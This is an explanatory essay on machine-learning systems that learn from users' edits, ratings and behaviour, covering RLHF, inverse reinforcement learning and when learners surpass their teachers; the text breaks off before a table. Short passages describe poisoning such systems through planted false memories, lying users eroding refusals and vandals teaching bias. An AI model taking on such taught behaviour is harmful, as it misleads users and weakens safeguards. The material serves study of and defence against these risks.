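# Learning from user behavior when users are unreliable or adversarial teachers

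## How deployed systems learn from the people who use them

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after release, much of it from their users. Recommender systems learn from clicks, chatbots from ratings and replies, and some driving systems from customers' cars. Anyone whose behavior helps train a system is its teacher, whether or not they know or intend it. Some teachers are skilled and careful, but others are distracted, share a mistaken belief with most of their colleagues, or want to make the system worse.

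Few people who use deployed systems sign up to teach them. In March 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, announced that it would train on how people use Copilot, its coding assistant. Since 24 April, GitHub may use the suggestions that people accept or modify, the code around their cursor and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts accounts that organizations provide to their staff. Copilot therefore learns from people on individual plans, who probably include more students and hobbyists than the staff of a typical software company.

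### One suggestion, four kinds of signal

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that averages a list of numbers. The assistant suggests a line that adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. The line works unless the list is empty, in which case it divides by zero and the program crashes.

The programmer might ignore the suggestion and type her own version, which checks for an empty list first. This gives the assistant's developer a demonstration, which is a record of a person doing the task that the system can learn to copy. She might keep the assistant's line and add the check to it, which is a correction and gives the developer both the faulty version and the repaired one. She might click thumbs-down, which is a rating, an explicit judgment of the output. Or she might accept the line, delete it a minute later, or type "this crashes on an empty list". She does these things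 to get on with her work, not to grade the model, but a developer can still infer a judgment from them. Behavior used this way is called implicit feedback.

These categories overlap, and one event can belong to several. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, get three training signals from a single edit. The edited text can serve as a demonstration. The original and edited texts can serve as a comparison in which the edited version is preferred. The number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other can serve as a penalty for training to reduce.

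The developer's choice among the three matters more when the teacher is imperfect. If the programmer fixes the crash but leaves a second bug in place, training on her text as a demonstration teaches the assistant the second bug. Training on the comparison relies only on her version being better than the assistant's, which it is. If she accepts the faulty line without reading it, the editing cost is zero, so the record is identical to that of a perfect suggestion. Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problems. That is plausible for a crash the programmer will run into the same afternoon, but much less so for a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

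Developers rely on implicit feedback because users rarely give explicit feedback. *UXBench* (2026), a study of AI assistants, found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions (0.16%), but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a similar pattern in Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, 372 users rated about 2% of their conversations, while about 67% of conversations had a follow-up message that researchers could examine for signs of satisfaction.

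Signals from user behavior are abundant but not always good. A person who repeats a request may be unhappy with the first answer or may just want another version. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), models trained on the content of feedback found in real chat logs improved on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, harder questions.

### Learning by copying

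The system learns from signals like these in two main ways. Both train a policy, the rule (usually a large neural network) that maps what a system observes to what it does. The coding assistant observes the code and messages so far, and each of its actions is to output the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce demonstrated actions. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the developer collects pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. For each pair the training program computes the probability that the policy currently gives to the recorded action. It then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this probability rises. Over n pairs, training maximizes

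(1/n) × Σ log π(a_i | s_i)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Nothing in this sum measures whether the action was any good. If half the programmers in the data leave out the check for an empty list, and nothing in the surrounding code separates them from the rest, a policy that fits the data well will leave it out about half the time.

Even when a policy learns from good demonstrations, its small errors compound, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. One slightly wrong action takes the policy into a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where its next action is worse, and so on. DAgger addresses this by having the expert say what to do in the situations the learner has actually reached. Users' corrections supply something similar without being requested, since users correct output the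 system actually produced.

### Learning from judgments

A thumbs-down on the averaging line does not contain the right line, so there is nothing to copy. The standard way of using such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets it out in three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, largely by imitation.
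2. People compare outputs and choose the better one. From their choices the developer trains a reward model, which takes a request and an output and returns a score r that predicts how people would judge it.
3. The policy generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the model from the first step.

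The second step normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2.0 to A, the averaging function with the check, and 0.5 to B, the one without it. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

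Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P for each recorded choice. In the example, a vote for A contributes 0.20 to this loss and a vote for B contributes 1.70, and the vote for B shifts the scores about four and a half times as much. A rater who picks the worse answer by mistake therefore has more effect than one who confirms the model's prediction. The shifts cancel out when 82% of the votes go to A, so the scores end up reflecting how raters vote, whatever their reasons. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, since it only has to be better than the alternative on the screen.

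Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the fact that, for the best policy under the reward and penalty of the third step, an output's reward can be calculated from how much more probable that policy makes the output than the original model did. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the developer can train the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected outputs without building a separate reward model.

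*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the same mathematics to other kinds of signal. It treats a comparison, a demonstration and a correction each as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × r) and r is the option's reward. The set contains two options for a comparison, and every course of action the person could have taken for a demonstration. β measures how closely people's choices follow the reward. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is high they nearly always choose the best option. With two options and β equal to 1, the formula is Bradley-Terry again. This gives developers a principled way to combine signals, but they have to choose a value for β, which means making an assumption about how good the teacher is.

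### Changing the weights and copying at run time

Both routes change the weights, but much of what looks like learning does not. If the programmer types "always check for empty lists", the assistant will usually do so for the rest of the session, because her message is now part of the context, the text that the model processes each time it produces output. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of a user who tells a model in a chat that it did a good job. The praise doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model.

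A stored memory carries such lessons from one session to the next, still without changing the model's weights. GitHub describes one in Copilot that saves a user's preferences for that user alone and facts about a code project for everyone who uses the memory in that project. Copilot stores each project fact with a pointer to the supporting code and checks the pointer before relying on the fact. It deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. Sharing makes the memory more useful but also lets one person's mistake reach colleagues. According to GitHub (2026), the engineers worried most about memories that were outdated, incorrect or planted on purpose, and they tested the system by seeding projects with false memories.

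Training can also build what a model learns in context into its weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method computes how probable the model finds each token of its original answer with and without the complaint in the context. Training then makes the tokens that the complaint made more probable more likely in future, and those it made less probable less likely, even when no complaint is present. The method calculates this update the same way whether or not the complaint is correct.

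How easily a developer can undo harmful learning depends on where the system stores what it learned. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) says that a developer can delete a harmful document that the system looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the system's weights.

### Batches and continuous updates

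Developers who do change the weights can do it in batches or continuously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot. In the batch version, the developer freezes CodeBot's weights, tests it and releases it. The developer then gathers user feedback for months, uses it to make a second version, and tests that version before releasing it. In the continuous version, the weights change each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so the model people use in month six differs from the one the developer tested.

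A system that learns continuously from its users can go wrong even if nobody attacks it. Suppose CodeBot declines to explain how to exploit a security flaw, and users reply that they are security professionals. Many are telling the truth, but some are lying. If training rewards whatever satisfies users, the model gradually refuses both groups less often. Transformer adds that if every piece of user feedback updated a model, bad actors could easily make it racist, a danger familiar since Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

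Batches give the developer time to inspect the data before training on it and the model before releasing it. In January 2026 the Oxford initiative judged that the most advanced models did not yet learn continuously at scale. But developers choose how long to leave between batches, and the gap can be short. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release a retrained model every five hours after automated tests.

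### Why developers want user data

Given these risks, a developer could train only on data from people it has hired and checked. One reason to use data from ordinary use as well is that it is more realistic. Jackson and colleagues note that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. GitHub built its first models from public code and hand-crafted samples, then added data from Microsoft employees at work. It reports, without giving figures, that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. Acceptance is itself a user reaction, so this result shows that people liked the suggestions better, not whether the code was better.

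Data from users also match the model more closely than other data do. Lambert explains that preference data work best when people judge outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, and users of a released model do this routinely. Misra and colleagues observe that users will also edit a draft until it suits them, which reveals preferences they may not have listed in their instructions or even been aware of.

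Users' edits also cost almost nothing to collect. By contrast, Lambert puts a smaller contract for paid comparisons at about $500,000 for perhaps six weeks of deliveries, and expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. No paid workforce could match the number of users' edits either. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete model alone handles over 400 million requests a day.

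At that volume no one can check each teacher, which raises two questions. The first is how far the quality of the teachers limits the learner. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation learning does not, in general, aim to outperform the expert, although some methods do. A policy trained against a reward model can outperform its raters by producing code that none of them could have written, but it still moves toward whatever they approve of. The second question is how developers can keep bad teaching out when the programmer who read the averaging line and the one who did not both pressed the same key.

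## Careless, biased, strategic and malicious teachers

A programmer who accepts a faulty line of code without reading it is careless. One who accepts it because he wrongly believes that the language handles empty lists is biased. One who accepts it to get more suggestions in the same style is strategic, and one who accepts it to make the assistant worse is malicious. All four press the same key, but collecting more data only helps against carelessness.

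### Four kinds of bad teaching

Whether teaching is bad depends on the target, meaning what the developer wants the system to learn, such as correct code, lawful driving or whatever a user enjoys.

Random error means mistakes that are independent from one teacher or occasion to the next. The usual formal model is a label-flip matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each correct one. For a rater who sorts answers into good and bad, it might look like this:

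| The answer is | Rater marks it good | Rater marks it bad |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If each rating is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of 11 independent ratings is wrong only about 1% of the time. Users can also have different error rates on good and bad answers. For example, a user who rarely bothers to click thumbs-down will mislabel many more bad answers than good ones.

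The matrix has the same error rate for easy and hard judgments, but people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The Boltzmann model captures this pattern. It is the exp(β × r) rule from the previous section, with r replaced by the action's value, which is the reward it brings now plus the reward it leads to later. Suppose answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0. A rater with β = 0.5 picks A about 62% of the time, and a rater with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. If A is worth only 0.1 more than B, the rater with β = 5 picks A about 62% of the time.

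Researchers call such a teacher noisily rational. Work on learning rewards from people still typically assumes a teacher who is either perfect or noisily rational, according to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). The choice between the matrix and the Boltzmann model matters in practice. A teacher whose labels flip 10% or 15% of the time gets even obvious comparisons wrong, leaving labels that no reward function can explain (*Residual Reward Models*, 2025).

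Systematic error means mistakes that many teachers share. The simplest model adds a fixed bias to each judgment:

rating = true quality + bias + random error

Suppose raters score answers out of ten, all of them score long answers one point too high, and their random errors have a standard deviation of two points. Averaging four ratings cuts the standard deviation of the random error to one point, and averaging 400 cuts it to 0.1. The bias is still one point, so the extra ratings make the developer more confident in a wrong score.

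Real biases usually depend on what the person is judging. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. RLHF normally uses one fixed rationality parameter β for all raters and comparisons, so it treats errors like this as noise.

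A strategic teacher changes their behavior to influence what the system will do for them later. For example, a mother who enjoys a nursery rhyme with her son might still skip it so that the music service does not fill her recommendations with nursery rhymes. Studies of recommender systems have found users behaving this way. The formal model is an agent who predicts how the system will respond to each possible signal and sends the one that leads to the result they prefer. Developers can try to remove the motive to act strategically. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) studies learning algorithms under which people serve their own interests best by answering truthfully.

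A malicious teacher teaches false or harmful things on purpose. Like a strategic teacher, a malicious one has a goal, but that goal involves making the system worse. The mother would stop skipping the song if the service had a button for "I like this, but don't recommend more", whereas a vandal would have no use for one. Strategic and malicious teaching overlap when someone profits from making the system worse for others, as a seller does by buying fake ratings.

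### Hard cases

A self-driving car might learn from recordings of human drivers, nearly all of whom roll through a particular stop sign at walking pace. If the car is meant to learn the traffic law, this is a systematic error, and more recordings will contain it too. It may not be an error if the car is meant to learn how people like to drive. The behavior would be strategic only if a driver did it to influence how the car drives later.

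A user asks whether her business plan will work, gets an accurate "no", and clicks thumbs-down. If the feedback is meant to measure accuracy and many users react this way, her click is part of a systematic error. If she clicks because she hopes for more encouragement next time, it is strategic. If she takes the button to mean "did you like this answer?", her click is truthful, and the developer is wrong to read it as a judgment of accuracy.

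A tester may send a chatbot abusive messages out of curiosity rather than malice. If the developer trains on them, they could still do as much harm as a vandal's messages, so a filter should remove both. The tester's intent matters more for prevention than for filtering, because someone who is only curious would probably be just as happy with a copy of the chatbot that does not learn.

The hardest case is a rater with an uncommon but sincere view. Suppose she prefers blunt answers and nine in ten raters prefer gentle ones. She is reporting her taste correctly, but a method that scores raters by their agreement with the majority will mark her as careless or hostile. On a question of fact, she may be the only one who is right, like a statistician answering the Linda problem. Data cannot settle how much her taste should count. As Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward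 Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Careless, biased, strategic and malicious users can all produce the same feedback. Suppose 30% of 1,000 users give a thumbs-down to a correct answer. Every user might have a 30% chance of clicking the wrong button, or 300 of them might share a false belief, want the assistant to answer differently in future, or be trying to sabotage it. Asking everyone again would partly distinguish these cases. If the errors are random, only about 30% of those who clicked thumbs-down will do so again, while nearly all the biased, strategic or malicious users will. Telling those three groups apart requires knowing what they want.

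### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Working out what someone wants from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot succeed on behavior alone. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Behavior depends on two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which says how much the person wants each outcome. The other is a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Their policy is p(R).
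2. Suppose the learner already knows the policy perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Watching them for longer then adds nothing.
3. Every reward function fits this policy. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior anyway.
4. A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can generate the person's behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself.
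5. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. In the last, they want the opposite of everything they do and fail every time.
6. Every sensible explanation has a mirror image of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. Producing it takes little more than two minus signs.
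7. Sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, because they have to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include that.

If all seven steps hold, a learner that prefers simple explanations will choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 3 to 6, provided the programming language can briefly express operations like flipping a sign. They argue for step 7 but leave it as a conjecture. The main conclusion does not depend on step 7, because step 6 already means that a learner cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

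Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the learner does after seeing the evidence, some reward function consistent with that evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

They illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and be trusting the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. Either goal explains the call, even though the two are exact opposites.

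### Breaking the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann write that this is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Even the weak assumption that people are more likely to choose what they want than its opposite rules out the mirror-image explanations. The Boltzmann model with a positive β includes this assumption and adds a stronger one about how errors depend on value.

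If someone could inspect the procedure in Alice's head and find that it estimates the odds from the cards, they would know she wanted money, although they would first have to work out which parts of her brain represent cards. They could also ask her, but her answer is more behavior, so it helps only if they assume she usually tells the truth.

Developers often have an easier task, because many of the things they want a model to learn are facts. For example, whether a function crashes on an empty list does not depend on what the programmer wanted. Developers can therefore detect a teacher's errors directly with a trusted set, a small collection of examples they have checked for correctness, although this helps much less with matters of taste.

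A developer can also avoid the problem through imitation learning, which copies people's behavior, including their mistakes, without inferring the goals behind it. But Armstrong and Mindermann observe that researchers often try to infer rewards because they want a system that outperforms people or works in new situations.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how a learner can infer people's preferences using explicit assumptions about human error. One of these assumptions is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $100 in 30 days is worth less than $110 in 31 days (3.23 against 3.44). Such a person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

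Evans and colleagues simulated a town where someone walks to lunch three times and ends up at a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A learner that treats all mistakes as noise infers that the person prefers donuts. Their learner also accounts for temptation. Because the person reached the cafe by a long detour that avoided the donut store, it assigns a 59% probability that they really prefer the cafe.

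Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them agreed. This is weak support, because the margin of error was seven points and the walker was imaginary, so they had no true preference to check against. The result still shows that a person's most frequent choice is not always the best guess about what they want.

### Why a known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner that knows a person's bias can learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. They simulated people with various biases in 20 small artificial worlds and calculated what an ideal learner could infer from their actions. With enough data, all but one of the types of bias they tried had some strength at which the learner learned more.

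In a driving simulation, a learner got more information about drivers' preferences when the drivers planned less far ahead. It had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. The sets differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their preferences, so the learner got only 0.3% of the information it needed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The learner got about 50% of the information it needed from these drivers.

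Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or far better. A rater with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time when the gap in value is 1 and 88% of the time when the gap is 4, so how often she picks the better answer reveals the size of the gap.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found a related limit for people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. Suppose an observer knows only that the person's choices fall less and less short of the best option on average. The observer can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee learning how much better it is. If the person instead keeps choosing noisily, based on estimates of each option's value that approach the true values, the observer can recover those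 values from how often the person chooses each option.

### When the learner has the wrong model of the teacher

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. All of these results come from simulations, in which the researchers knew the true bias.

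Nobody has a perfect model of how people err, so it matters how badly a small inaccuracy misleads the learner. Hong and colleagues proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the teacher, there is a possible teacher who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the learner is still badly wrong about that teacher. But this teacher has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

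In the optimistic result, the expected error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the teacher. This result needs an extra condition, which is roughly that if raising a reward makes some action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again.

They also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching a pad off to one side. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the teacher from a near-perfect player towards an imitation of the real players.

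Hong and colleagues measure error as the numerical distance between the true and inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) object to this measure in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the person's preferences the same, while flipping the sign of very small rewards hardly changes the numbers but reverses the preferences. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank possible policies.

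On this measure, a wrong β causes no error, because changing β only scales the inferred rewards up or down. A mistake in the discount rate, which describes how much less a person values later rewards, is much more serious. Some parts of a reward function cancel out over time at one discount rate, so they don't affect behavior. At a slightly different rate they no longer quite cancel, and if they are large enough, what remains can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny mistake in the discount rate can therefore produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The same is true of a tiny mistake about how actions affect the world.

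The two sets of findings are compatible. Skalse and Abate rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, and they suggest that restricting the possibilities might avoid the problem. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to find only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad. What users want from a chatbot is far less restricted, so the Lunar Lander result is weak evidence that a roughly correct model of the teacher would be good enough for a chatbot.

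Even a correct model of the teacher leaves some ambiguity about what the teacher wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. That guarantee doesn't extend to other environments, for instance when a car that learned on dry roads has to drive on ice.

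The finding that a wrong β is harmless also assumes that one β applies to all the data. If some judgments are more reliable than others, a single β gives the unreliable ones too much weight. Horter and colleagues therefore set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

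where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. Because D depends on the answer the rater chose and not just on the question, a statistician who gets the Linda question right keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on data in which the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. But the researchers generated these preferences themselves, from questions designed to trigger known biases. They also used 20 checked examples of each bias to correct the language model where it tended to misidentify the biased answer. The method therefore still needs someone to judge which choices are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann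 showed that behavior cannot supply that judgment.

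## Can a learner become better than its teachers?

A system that learns from people's behavior will pick up some of their mistakes, so it may seem that it can never be better at a task than they are. The argument for such a ceiling has three premises:

1. Training makes the learner's behavior match its data.
2. The data are records of what its teachers did.
3. A learner that matches a mixture of its teachers' actions does no better than the best of them.

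A learner is "better" than its teachers here if it scores higher on the task on average, for example by winning more chess games or writing fewer functions that crash. Each of the three premises is true in some conditions and false in others.

### When the ceiling holds

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the third premise for an idealized learner. They assume that it has unlimited data, that it can represent any pattern in them, and that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the action in any given situation. The proof is short:

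1. Imitation learning makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. With unlimited data, the policy that does this best gives each action the average of the probabilities that the teachers give it.
2. A policy's expected score is the sum of each action's score times its probability. The learner's expected score is therefore the average of its teachers' expected scores.
3. An average is never higher than the highest number that goes into it.

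Suppose three programmers write functions that need a check for an empty list. One includes the check 90% of the time, another 60% and the third 30%. A model that imitates all three equally will include it 60% of the time, less often than the best programmer does.

A bigger model doesn't necessarily help. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyzes student models that are trained to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error. A developer who only measures how closely the student matches the teacher will not see this error.

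### Turning a mixture into a vote

A trained policy only supplies probabilities, and the program that runs it must choose an action. Most programs do this with a setting called temperature (τ). They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change, and the model imitates the mixture faithfully.

In the example, the model gives the check a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 0.5 this becomes 69%, at 0.1 it becomes 98%, and near zero the model includes the check every time. It is then more reliable than the programmer who remembers the check 90% of the time, although its weights have not changed. Choosing the most probable action amounts to a majority vote among the teachers.

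Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner outperforms its best teacher at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable action. This happens, for instance, with a single teacher who knows the right action but sometimes picks one at random.

A learner can also become better than its teachers when they know different subjects. Suppose five teachers each know one of five subjects and guess at random among four possible answers in the other four. Each teacher is right 40% of the time overall. On any question, one teacher knows the answer and the other four guess, so the right answer gets 40% of the probability and each wrong answer gets 20%. A learner that samples at low temperature is therefore always right.

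### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million weights on games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and did not give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

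At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. Elsewhere the paper gives the model capped at 1000 a rating of about 1450, which is still a large improvement, since a player rated 1450 would expect to take more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes most blunders.

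Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model capped at 1500 failed because its teachers were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't fully explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, moves in common positions were less varied in the data with higher caps. But this comparison covers only three caps and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. It may also be that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whoever teaches it.

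The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. They stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### When most teachers are wrong

A vote helps only if the right answer tends to win it. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each right 60% of the time. All three are right in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With more voters it does better still, but if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes it worse:

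| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A shared misconception can easily push voters' accuracy below 50%. If 60% of programmers wrongly believe that their language handles empty lists, a model that imitates them faithfully will still include a check for empty lists 40% of the time. At low temperature, which favors the most common answer, it will almost never include the check. Developers can give more weight to reliable raters, but they first have to identify them.

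When a question has many possible answers, the vote can succeed even if most teachers are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert had 20% of the facts right and a randomly chosen wrong answer for each of the others. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text from 100 of these experts. At a temperature of zero, the model got over 80% of the facts right, but at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

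### Teachers who know different things

Abreu and colleagues call this kind of improvement skill denoising, and they describe two others. In skill selection, the learner benefits because people say more about the subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that imitates that text will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. The ceiling proof doesn't apply here because it requires each teacher to be equally likely to supply the data in every situation.

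For two teachers a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both at a temperature of 1 only if the average of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over the test questions is positive. Here r is a teacher's expected score on a question and g is the share of the training data on that question that comes from that teacher. In other words, the better teacher on a question should usually be the one who says more about it.

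Selection can also overcome a shared misconception. Suppose one person in ten is a lawyer and the other nine all hold the same false belief about a law. If everyone writes about it equally often, 90% of the text is wrong. But if each lawyer writes 20 times as much as each non-lawyer, 20 of every 29 statements are right, and a learner at low temperature gives the right answer.

In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model still became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. Users of an AI assistant may not keep to what they know. People often ask for help with things they don't understand, so most people who rate an answer about tax law are probably not tax lawyers.

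In skill generalization, the learner combines facts that no single teacher knows all of. For example, one expert may know which country a person was born in, and another may know that country's capital. The learner has to name the capital of the person's birth country.

This was much harder. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combined facts that individual experts did know. It answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, while a simple guessing strategy got 20%. Rephrasing the training text in different ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the country, it answered over 60% correctly.

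### Learning from judgments instead of actions

The ceiling argument also assumes that the data only record what teachers did. Ratings and rankings contain something else, namely which actions people think are better. In 2019 Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method that uses rankings to learn from poor demonstrations. It works in three steps:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
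2. The developer trains a reward model to give higher scores to the higher-ranked demonstrations, using the same kind of formula as RLHF.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for behavior with the highest predicted score, even if nobody demonstrated it.

For example, if the higher-ranked demonstrations of walking are also faster, the reward model may predict that walking faster than any of them is even better. This prediction can be wrong, since the rankings don't cover behavior beyond the best demonstration.

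Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, compared T-REX with behavior cloning and their own method, MinSubFI. MinSubFI trains a policy to do at least as well as the demonstrations on each of several measurements, such as how far a spacecraft lands from its pad and how fast it is spinning. The developer has to choose these measurements and know whether higher or lower is better for each.

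For five simulated tasks, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations each from an imperfect computer-trained policy. They also collected demonstrations of Lunar Lander from inexperienced human players. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker are simulated robots that learn to move. The table gives average scores, with the first column measured on demonstrations that the researchers kept out of training:

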